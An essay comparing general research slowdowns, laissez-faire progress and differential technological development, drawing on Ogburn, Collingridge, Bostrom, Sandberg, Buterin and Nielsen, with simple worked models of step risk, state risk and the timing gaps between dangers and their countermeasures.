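# Slowing technological research, letting it run, or choosing what comes first: the case for differential technological development

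## What slowing, sequencing and letting progress run mean

Differential technological development is a strategy for choosing the order in which technologies arrive. Its advocates, following a principle of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, want to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. It competes with two other responses to the worry that new technology can arrive faster than laws, institutions and people adjust to it. One is to slow research in general. The other is to let research run and deal with its effects as they appear.

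The pace of research matters because laws take time to pass. Suppose that a technology's power doubles every six months and that a legislature needs three years to pass a law. The technology doubles six times in those three years, so when the law takes effect it is 2^6, or 64, times as powerful as when the drafters studied it. In general the factor is 2^(L/d), where L is the time it takes to legislate and d is the doubling time, so it depends only on the ratio of the two. The factor falls to 8 if the doubling time stretches to a year or if the legislature finishes in eighteen months. A one-year halt during drafting lowers it to 16, but only for laws then in preparation. Once research resumes its old pace, the factor for the next law is 64 again.

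Doublings at about that rate do occur. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 it was about five hours for the best measured model, and Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached roughly twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

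Task length is a rough measure of a model's power. A model that can handle jobs 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. The factor of 64 measures how out of date the drafters' picture is, and how much harm follows from that depends on the law. A law that makes companies liable for damage may age better than one that sets a technical threshold.

### Three answers and four stages

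A general slowdown lowers the pace of all research, or of a whole field, without choosing among its technologies. A pause halts one line of research for a stated time or until some condition is met. Differential technological development need not change the overall pace, but somebody has to judge in advance which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. Letting progress run doesn't require that judgement. Researchers, firms and buyers determine the pace and order of development, and courts and regulators step in once harms appear.

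Any of these policies can apply to research (finding out how something works), development (turning the finding into a working product), deployment (putting the product to use) or spread (other people acquiring or copying it). Limiting one stage does not limit the others. A government that stops funding a line of research leaves every existing product on the market. If it bans the sale of a product, laboratories can continue their research, and their findings will be ready to use when the ban ends. Export controls may keep a technology from a rival for years while the industry at home develops it at full speed. People who call for "slowing down" a technology therefore convey little unless they specify which stage they mean.

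### Where the worry came from

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called this worry cultural lag. He argued that tools, machines and goods change first, and that the customs and laws that fit people to them follow later, sometimes by decades. In one case he worked out in detail, he estimated that American industry had become dangerous enough by some point between 1850 and 1870 to need a system of compensation for injured workers. Those workers still had to sue under negligence law suited to an age of hand tools, and an employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had been injured because of a fellow worker's mistake. General compensation laws spread through the states only after 1910, and Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

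The remedy was already known, since Germany had adopted such a scheme in the 1880s. Ogburn attributed the delay to slow legislatures and to the fact that one class suffered the accidents while the whole society had to agree to the change. He proposed making adjustment faster, not holding back the machines. His idea stayed popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its reception, although critics faulted it for subjectivity. They were partly right, because someone has to decide when a law *ought* to have changed. Ogburn had no early accident statistics, so he set his starting date using the growth of industry and accident rates from the 1910s.

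Five years later, the Bishop of Ripon proposed working on the other side of the ratio. Preaching in Leeds around the time of the British Association's annual science meeting there, he suggested closing "every physical and chemical laboratory" for ten years and redirecting the energy to the lost art of getting on together. Time's *At Leeds* (1927) reported that the New York Times doubted he was serious. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge compared him to a grandmother alarmed by trains going at 40 miles an hour. The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) called the plan impractical but expressed respect for the idea behind it, that science was going too fast for "man's powers of absorption".

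Two details of the bishop's plan still look sensible. He exempted physiological research, so even this sweeping holiday involved a choice among sciences, and he said what the time was for. The plan's weakness was that it intervened at the research stage. In a passage that the Auckland *Sun* printed under the headline *Bishop's Hint to Scientists*, he said people could get on very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. Closing laboratories would not have brought that about, because aircraft and radio sets were already in production and engineers in the factories could have gone on improving and selling them.

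In a 2000 essay for *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He singled out genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics because an engineered germ or a tiny machine might copy itself without limit, whereas a bomb goes off only once. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy also considered building shields against each danger, but rejected the idea because he expected the shields to come too late and to be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against. If he was right about shields, that would seriously weaken the case for differential technological development, which relies on protective technologies being feasible in time.

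The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that benefits and dangers grow from the same research, so broad relinquishment would cancel cancer treatments along with weapons and push the work underground, to the least responsible people. But he endorsed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline under which nanotechnologists would forgo devices able to replicate in a natural environment. He also favoured making each replicator fetch its instructions from a central server, which would restrict its spread without restricting research. By his own account, he and Joy differed over how fine-grained relinquishment should be.

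Kurzweil argued that defences keep up by pointing to computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each attack left the world working and engineers could then improve their defences. Kurzweil granted that viruses are rarely deadly and replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. Perhaps they would, but a more intense response does not help if no one can recover from the first failure.

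### The dilemma of control

Joy wanted to act before the dangers were visible, while Kurzweil was readier to manage them as they came. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already described the standard difficulties with these two approaches as a single dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him.

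His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Today the harms are obvious, but too much else depends on the car to change it easily. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recast the argument as a formal dilemma in which trying to control a technology early fails because the predictions are unreliable, and reacting later fails because the technology has become rigid.

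People who would let progress run can cite this dilemma to argue that early restrictions are guesswork and may block something harmless, while people who would slow it can argue that anyone who waits for evidence will act too late. Neither reading is wrong. A slowdown lengthens the period in which a technology is still easy to change, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma, because people discover many harms only through use, and slower use delays that discovery. If cars had spread at half the speed, the smog would have come later too. A slowdown helps only where people can learn about harms in other ways, such as laboratory tests, small trials or theory.

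Differential technological development looks even more vulnerable to the difficulty of prediction, since it has to sort technologies before they exist. Croy's main criticism of Collingridge helps answer this objection. He argued that prediction comes in degrees. Nobody could foresee much about the car in 1908, but people in 1990 could say a good deal about the electric car. Judging which of two technologies is more dangerous also takes less foresight than predicting what either will do.

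Collingridge himself proposed favouring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. He wanted to keep several technical options open and preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money and that nobody can price it early on. In 1908, for example, no one could have said what monitoring air pollution would cost or whether it would be worth it. Croy thought it would be enough if some of the options under development were correctable. That seems right for most technologies, but it fits badly where a mistake could leave nobody to correct it, and most of the argument over slowing research is about such cases.

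### What waiting adds and what it leaves alone

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Permanence distinguishes these outcomes from disasters that humanity could recover from.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If a bicycle kept on the street has a 2% hazard of theft per year, the cumulative risk over ten years, H, is 0.2, and the probability of losing the bicycle is 1 − e^(−H), or about 18%. This is less than 20% because a thief can take the bicycle only once, so the later years count only if it is still there. Over fifty years, H reaches 1 and the probability rises to about 63%.

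State risk grows with the time spent in some condition. A patient with a weak artery faces a state risk, because each year adds a chance of rupture. Step risk comes once, when a particular advance is made, no matter how long one waits to make it. The operation to repair the artery is a step risk. Delaying it for a year adds a year's chance of rupture and doesn't make the surgery safer, unless the surgeon improves in that time.

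Asteroids and nuclear arsenals are state risks, and the usual example of a step risk is the first superintelligent AI. Some technologies bring both. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which was a step risk. The arsenals that followed have been a state risk ever since. They are man-made, and their danger grows the longer they exist. This counts against the inference in *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, that most existential risk lies in transitions because humans cause most of it.

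The effect of delay follows from a short formula. Let h be the yearly hazard of the present state, T the years of waiting, and p the probability that the step ends in catastrophe. Humanity comes through if it survives the wait and then the step, so the total probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)·e^(−hT). With a hazard of one in a thousand per year and a step risk of 10%, numbers chosen only for illustration, the results are these:

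| Course | Step risk when taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Take the step at once | 10% | 10.0% |
| Wait 10 years, learn nothing | 10% | 10.9% |
| Wait 20 years, learn nothing | 10% | 11.8% |
| Wait 10 years, halve the step risk | 5% | 5.9% |

Waiting adds risk if nobody uses the time to make the step safer. An extra year lowers total risk only if it cuts the step risk by more than h(1 − p), where h is the yearly risk while waiting and p is the step risk. Here that threshold is about 0.09 of a percentage point.

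The formula assumes that a successful step ends the state risk, as an asteroid defence would end most of the danger from asteroids. If the technology does not affect the danger, delaying it adds no state risk. How much risk a delay adds therefore depends heavily on how much protection the technology is expected to provide.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural hazards, which a well-behaved superintelligence might avert, add about 0.0001 of a percentage point of risk per year. If they were the only other risk, a year's delay would remove about ten thousand times as much risk as it added. But this comparison overstates the case for delay, because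 waiting also prolongs exposure to larger risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. By McAleese's rule, haste becomes the better choice once a year of waiting adds more than about one percentage point of risk from all other sources combined. Bostrom also judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book.

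McAleese's one point a year depends on research being done, not on time passing. Suppose a general slowdown halves the speed of everything, including safety research. Work that would have taken ten years now takes twenty, the step arrives with the same preparation as before, and the total in the table rises from 10.9% to 11.8%. A general slowdown can help only through activities that keep their pace while technology slows, such as court cases, elections, treaty talks and the lawmaking whose slowness worried Ogburn. Safety research is one of these only if the slowdown exempts it, much as the bishop exempted physiology, and whoever grants that exemption has begun to choose what comes first.

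## How differential technological development works

The case for deliberately choosing the order in which technologies are developed goes back to a few paragraphs in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He began by arguing that if a feasible technology could bring large profits, it is probably impossible to prevent. The world has many independent powers and little surveillance, and a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories can be developed almost anywhere. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited damage, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

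Governments and funders can still change how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which arrives first. Bostrom therefore called for differential technological development. He wanted to promote antiviral drugs, sensors, diagnostics and protective gear while holding back biological weapons. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

Delaying a technology is easier than banning it, because a delay only has to hold developers back until the protection is ready, while a ban fails once any developer succeeds, however late. A ban that leaks after eight years may therefore still have been a good delay. Against a self-replicating machine, though, even a delay must be leakproof while it lasts, which makes Bostrom's principle hardly gentler than a ban in the worst cases. He imagined a laboratory that had just built an assembler, a device able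 to construct almost anything atom by atom, at a time when destructive replicators were much easier to make than defences against them. He wanted temporary limits on the use of assemblers, thorough monitoring and, if persuasion failed, force against countries that refused to join.

### Later versions

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in passages that *Differential technological development*, an introduction compiled from earlier writings, quotes at length. He answered the objection that cutting funds for a risky field is futile because someone will do the work anyway. He replied that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funding can change all of these. He argued that this holds even if we grant a strong form of the objection's premise, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It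 states that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

He also noticed that scientists almost never raise the futility objection against increases in their funding, although it applies there too, since the extra money is wasted if foreign researchers will do the work regardless. This may be self-serving bias, or it may reflect national interest, because a country that expects the harm to come whatever it does may decide to seek the benefits that go to the inventor.

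In a 2019 paper on civilisation's vulnerability to its own inventions, Bostrom restated the principle with more emphasis on existential risk. He also wrote of slowing the "development" of dangerous technologies, where in 2002 he had written "implementation". Limits on use could satisfy the 2002 version, but the 2019 version, taken literally, requires slowing research as well.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord emphasised speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He wrote that this may reduce existential risk even if preventing a risky technology is too difficult. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, gave tentative reasons for the same preference in a post. It suggested that restrictions meet more resistance than new programmes because people like funding and access to knowledge, that restrictions have a patchy record,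 and that they can block benefits unrelated to the risk.

### Two dates and the gap between them

Changing the order in which technologies arrive can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10, and that it creates a hazard rate of 2% per year until a countermeasure ends the danger in year 15. The cumulative hazard is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The general formula is 1 − e^(−h(C − D)), where h is the yearly hazard rate, D is the year the dangerous technology arrives, and C is the later year the countermeasure arrives.

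| Course | Danger arrives | Countermeasure arrives | Gap in years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Delay the danger by three years | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 | 3.9% |
| Hasten the countermeasure by three years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 3.9% |
| Halt both for three years | Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Slow everything, so that both take half as long again | Year 15 | Year 22.5 | 7.5 | 13.9% |

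The risk depends on how long a dangerous technology exists before its countermeasure. Delaying the technology reduces the risk as much as speeding up the countermeasure by the same amount of time, while halting work on both postpones them without changing the risk. A general slowdown increases the risk because it lengthens the dangerous period. It would leave the risk unchanged only if it also cut the yearly hazard by a third, for instance by giving governments time to pass laws that made misuse harder.

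The example assumes that the countermeasure removes all the danger. If it left a risk of 0.2% per year, that would add as much risk over fifty years as the original gap did in five. A more effective countermeasure might then be worth more than an earlier one.

The example also treats the two dates as independent, but often they are not. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) mentions AI companies' common argument that they must build better systems to make progress on aligning them, that is, on getting them to pursue what people intend. Suppose that the last four of the countermeasure's fifteen years consist of tests on the dangerous technology itself. If the danger arrives in year 13 instead of year 10, the researchers finish the preparatory work in year 11 and then wait two years for something to test. The countermeasure arrives in year 17, the gap is four years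 and the probability of catastrophe is 7.7%, compared with 3.9% in the table. If the danger still arrives in year 10, faster preparation cannot bring the gap below four years either, because the tests cannot end before year 14. Only quicker tests, or tests on a harmless stand-in, can do that.

### How one technology makes another safer

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, 2022) develops the idea for governments and research funders. It considers how the technologies in a portfolio affect one another, whereas earlier work on responsible innovation mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. Its model is the preferential development of low-emission energy.

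Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, as carbon capture equipment does to a coal plant. A defensive technology reduces the risk without changing the risky technology. A substitute provides similar benefits with less danger, as the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals do. The boundaries are loose. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on the joint paper, counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the car's basic technology alone, but they could equally be called modifications of the car.

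Distinguishing between safety, defensive and substitute technologies is useful because each depends on different people's cooperation. The owner of the dangerous technology has to accept a safety technology, but potential victims can often adopt a defence without asking the owner. A substitute has to appeal to the dangerous technology's users, which may work if they want refrigeration but not if they want a weapon.

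Without that cooperation, a protective technology can arrive in time and still accomplish little. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began introducing these locks in the 1960s, but many officers resented them, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. The date that matters in the two-technology example is therefore when people start using the countermeasure, which can be long after its invention.

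The group claimed less for the idea over successive versions. The 2022 abstract of *Differential technology development* proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. The revised abstract of late 2023 offered "one lens" for generating options, which officials would then weigh against other considerations. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink 2024), also dropped the old name. The more modest claim is easier to defend, because shrinking one gap may widen another, and a rule about timing provides no way to weigh the benefits people lose while they wait.

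### When delay and acceleration are feasible

Changing the order in which two technologies arrive requires speeding up or delaying at least one of them. In a passage from their joint paper quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, Sandbrink and colleagues concede that delay may be difficult unless a single actor or a few coordinating actors lead the field. For technologies that affect the balance of global power, they expect international organisations to have the most leverage.

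Sandberg surveyed past bans and concluded that a ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, if few people want it, or if one body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people badly want the technology and can make it cheaply in small workshops. He also found that research and commercialisation are easier to restrain than the technologies themselves. Scientists and firms work in the open and depend on funding and reputation, while a ban is less likely to deter criminals, who are already breaking the law.

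Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. House locks are worth having, he argues, even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that a technology's commercial potential can change. Opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, without any law against them. Bostrom would presumably reply that a household survives a burglary, whereas a self-replicating weapon has to escape only once to cause disaster. But his own principle calls for delay, and an imperfect ban is one way to get it. They disagree mainly about how long one can rely on such a ban.

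According to Sandberg, speeding up a protective technology works best in neglected fields, where early money buys a lot of progress, and where researchers can improve an existing technical core. The technology should also act directly on the danger, and people should be able to agree on whether it has worked.

Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets these conditions unusually well. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most of the encryption in common use, and cryptographers foresaw this early enough to develop replacements. The threat is inherent in what such a computer can do, and the new encryption counters it directly. Timing is still a concern, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists. Anyone who must keep a secret for twenty years therefore needs the new encryption twenty years before the machine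 arrives.

Another advantage of acceleration is that it doesn't need everyone's agreement. If each of twenty laboratories independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that it becomes a blessing when the project is protective, because the project can go ahead even if nineteen funders wrongly turn it down, as long as the twentieth sees its value. This holds only if funders can tell protective projects from dangerous ones. If each of the twenty independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a protective one, the chance that at least one funds it is again about 64%.

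### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, based his outlook on the accelerating half of the principle. Fortune (2023) presented his 10,000-word essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed with the optimists that delaying technology does great harm, but he treated AI as an exception that calls for unusual care. He distrusted both camps' remedies because too many meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as the cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes him.

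Vitalik Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stood for "defensive", but he also allowed "decentralized" and "differential", and by January 2025 he was using all three together. Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) wants to speed up technologies that improve people's ability to defend themselves more than their ability to do harm, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. His models are democratic Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where many communities long lived beyond the reach of states. His counterexample, a medieval lord's castle, meets the first condition but not the second, because it protects the lord but also lets him dominate the people outside. The advances he listed for the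 year include growing attention to clean indoor air, a system that lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts, and cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest.

This programme only speeds up the countermeasure, leaving the danger's date unchanged. In the two-technology example, that works as well as delaying the danger, but only if the countermeasure can be sped up enough. Buterin expects that it can, because in the past one version of civilisation's technology has caused a problem and the next has fixed it, as happened with smog and the ozone hole. But people had years to respond to those problems, so these cases have the same weakness as Kurzweil's example of computer viruses.

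Buterin seems to have recognised this difficulty with AI, because his 2025 update includes a brake. ChainCatcher (2025), another cryptocurrency news site, reports that he proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial hardware that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99%. Liability fits his distrust of central control, since many courts and plaintiffs would apply it. The soft pause fits poorly because someone has to decide when to trigger it, which is a great deal of power even if many people share the decision. It would also deprive safety researchers of computing power unless they had an exemption. Buterin may still be right to want such a brake in reserve, but with it his programme no longer relies on acceleration alone.

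A British version, usually written def/acc, gives more attention to governments. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* divides the work into three steps. Funders first choose the areas that matter most and look there for technologies likely to favour defence. They then develop those technologies earlier, faster or further than the alternatives. They also plan in advance how defenders will adopt each technology, which is the step that went wrong with the nuclear locks. Moulange also quotes Matt Clifford, a prominent British advocate, who defines def/acc broadly as building infrastructure for a future "where our values win", a definition that could include a new missile.

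### Can anyone tell which technology is protective?

People have a poor record of judging technologies before their effects are visible. Sandberg recalls that when someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used a translation when designing the stealth bomber.

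Sandberg still thinks foresight is possible under some conditions. It is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one long before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can learn from its early forms. He thinks it is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and mixed. This complicates the view of Sandbrink and colleagues that AI is one of the most promising fields for the approach. By Sandberg's criteria, narrow AI tools, such as better screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, are more promising than AI as a whole.

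Nielsen reports that well-informed people often tell him a technology is "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive, but they disagree about which. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is meant to deter a first strike, but it also lets a country devastate another. A missile shield defends a country and may also make it readier to attack, because it no longer fears retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or give companies and governments a new way to control people. Bostrom's 2019 paper warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change.

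These disagreements have different sources. People largely agree on what the missile shield is for but disagree about how a rival government will react to it, so better forecasts of the technology would not settle the matter. For brain-computer interfaces, the answer depends on choices that engineers and owners have yet to make, such as whether the design is open and who controls the data. A funder can influence those choices. It therefore makes more sense to classify each project by its design and owner than to classify brain-computer interfaces as a whole.

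A technology can also protect its users at other people's expense. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of large SUVs, which protect the people inside but shift the danger to those in smaller cars. The post also notes that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender in the First World War and helped make it long and bloody. A technology that favours defence therefore doesn't always reduce harm, which is partly why Maxim's prediction failed.

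Some items on Bostrom's own 2002 list now look questionable. It included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to raise risk by default, and superintelligence, which Bostrom wanted early because it could help with other dangers, above all nanotechnology. Bostrom reasoned that the dangers of superintelligence would have to be faced at some point anyway. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and he wonders whether the classification just reflects people's current worries, which in 2002 were about nanotechnology. But he does not think Bostrom was plainly wrong, and finds it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to build its defences. If one of the field's founders and one of its most careful critics cannot confidently classify the most important technology on the list, funders shouldn't expect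 to do better by relying on labels.

Training from human feedback shows how the difficulty arises in practice. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described an influential form of the method in 2017. People compare pairs of a system's outputs and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to score well with that model. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. The method had a safety motive, since many goals are hard to specify and a system that pursues a badly specified goal may do harm.

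The method was also good for business. In 2022 OpenAI found that human raters preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Late that year the company used the same approach to train ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI. Nielsen does not discuss this case in his notes, but he is among those who think some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer.

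Whether human feedback research was protective depends on how far it brought forward the countermeasure and the danger. In the earlier example, the gap between them was five years. If the research brought the countermeasure forward by two years and the danger by one, the gap shrank to four years and the risk fell from 9.5% to 7.7%. If it brought the danger forward by three years instead, the gap grew to six years and the risk rose to 11.3%. A defender of the research can say that companies badly wanted useful chatbots and would soon have found another way to make them, so the danger moved very little. A critic can answer that a year or two of extra investment then mattered a great deal. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, so the dispute will probably stay open.

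Part of the answer was still foreseeable in 2017. A method that makes a system do what people want also makes it easier to sell, so anyone funding the work could have predicted that it would affect both dates, even if not by how much. The same is true of other safety research that produces a more capable or more pleasant product. Research that tests for dangerous behaviour has less commercial appeal, though it may have some, since customers also pay for reliability.

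Nielsen doubts that the category is defined well enough to rely on heavily, but he does not conclude that funders should abandon the principle. He wants them to re-evaluate each line of work regularly, consult independent evaluators with different backgrounds, and perhaps use prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. That seems right, and the two-technology example makes the task somewhat easier. A funder only needs to judge whether a project will advance the protective technology more than the dangerous one, not whether a technology is good or bad overall. The answer is clear enough to act on for quantum-safe encryption, but it is often a guess for work that improves AI systems generally, and the funder should recognize that such a grant could advance the danger more.

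### Technologies that people want

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress, an organisation that studies and promotes technological progress, prefers the principle to slowing progress across the board, which he considers a fundamental error. But he disagrees with Ord's reason for speeding up protective technologies, which is that risky ones may be too hard to prevent. Crawford objects that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so preventing them would be a loss even if it were easy. He argues that people want these technologies and should work on having them safely.

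The two-technology example supports him up to a point. Delaying the dangerous technology and hastening the countermeasure each reduce the risk to 3.9%, but the delay also loses three years of any benefits the dangerous technology would bring. If both options take similar resources, hastening is better. Convergence Analysis makes a related point about a technology that carries a tiny risk and would greatly improve people's lives. Slowing it would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake.

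But a technology is safe to have only if the protection is ready, and sometimes it won't be. Then Crawford's aim also requires a delay, and the question is whether three years of benefits are worth the extra 5.6 percentage points of risk. Delaying some technologies would also sacrifice hardly any benefit. Few people want a deadlier strain of a virus for its own sake, although they may want the knowledge gained from making one.

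Crawford's historical examples weaken his position more than he acknowledges. He thinks technology creates safety when people deliberately pursue it, and probably creates risk by default otherwise. But when X-rays were new, the public panicked about men seeing through women's clothes, and nobody worried about burns or cancer. Alexander Fleming did foresee resistance to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed them for years anyway. Making a technology safe from the start takes the same foresight as choosing which technologies to develop first, and it also requires people to heed warnings. Crawford grants that people need to get better at both foreseeing risks and acting on warnings, and that they can't wait for damage before responding when the damage would be existential.

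Nielsen's account of what he calls the safety loop suggests where Crawford's approach will work without much help. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Passengers could see the danger and bore it themselves, so airlines and manufacturers had strong reason to fix it. Nielsen expects the loop to fail when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, is spread thinly over many people or is hard to measure. Buyers then have little reason to pay for protection, and a company that provides it anyway has costs its competitors avoid. Public money for protective technology does the most good in those cases. One example is detecting new pathogens, where an early warning benefits everyone but no single customer has reason to pay for the whole system.

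## What a year of faster progress is worth

Whether three years of a technology's benefits are worth 5.6 percentage points of risk depends on how much a year of progress is worth. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* gives the most extravagant answer. It imagines an advanced civilisation settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and using the energy of its stars to run human minds on computers. By Bostrom's rough estimates, the supercluster has 10^13 stars, each star could power 10^42 computing operations per second, and a human mind needs 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If a life lasts a century, humanity forgoes 10^38 lives for every century it delays, or about 3 × 10^28 per second.

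People who doubt that a computer can have experiences can use Bostrom's lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still mean about 30 trillion fewer lives, a figure he rounds up to a hundred trillion.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasts one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses one percent of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. A one-year delay therefore makes up for the loss if it lowers the risk by just one part in a billion.

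This comparison depends on the length of the future and on the ethical premise that a life nobody gets to live is a loss, but not on the size of the population, which multiplies both sides. Bostrom granted that people who reject the premise and care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry, since the living benefit only from technologies that arrive in their lifetimes. He examined the question from their point of view in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

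Christiano argued in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014) that speed matters little in the long run because growth has to level off. An economy that grows by 2% a year multiplies by about 10^86 in ten thousand years, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Once growth has levelled off, a civilisation that grew quickly will look much the same as one that grew slowly. The direction it took, such as which values prevailed or whether anyone survived, will still matter in every later year.

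Faster progress still has some value if quality of life eventually reaches a plateau. Suppose life at the plateau is ten times as good as now and lasts a million years. Reaching it a year sooner replaces one year like the present with a year ten times as good, a gain equal to nine years of life at today's quality. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 100,000 such years.

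### A curve moved one year earlier

The gain of nine years assumes that humanity ends on the same date however fast it progresses. Ord questioned this in Forethought's paper *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He supposes that everything that determines the quality of life, from science and the economy to moral norms, jumps a year ahead and stays ahead. On a graph of quality against time, the whole curve moves one year to the left.

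Suppose, for example, that humanity has ten years left, and that quality of life is 1 in the first year and rises by 1 each year.

| Course | Years left | Quality, first to last year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 1 to 10 | 55 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 10 | 2 to 11 | 65 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 9 | 2 to 10 | 54 |

With a fixed end date, the jump removes the worst year and adds a new best one. If the end also comes sooner, the jump removes the first year without adding another, so the loss is always that year, whatever the shape of the curve. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

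A dying sun or an asteroid would end humanity on a fixed date, however fast we progressed, but nuclear war, exhausted resources or a fatal invention would probably come sooner if progress sped up. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't calling progress bad. He argues that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it also brings the end closer. Economic models usually miss this problem because they assume the future never ends.

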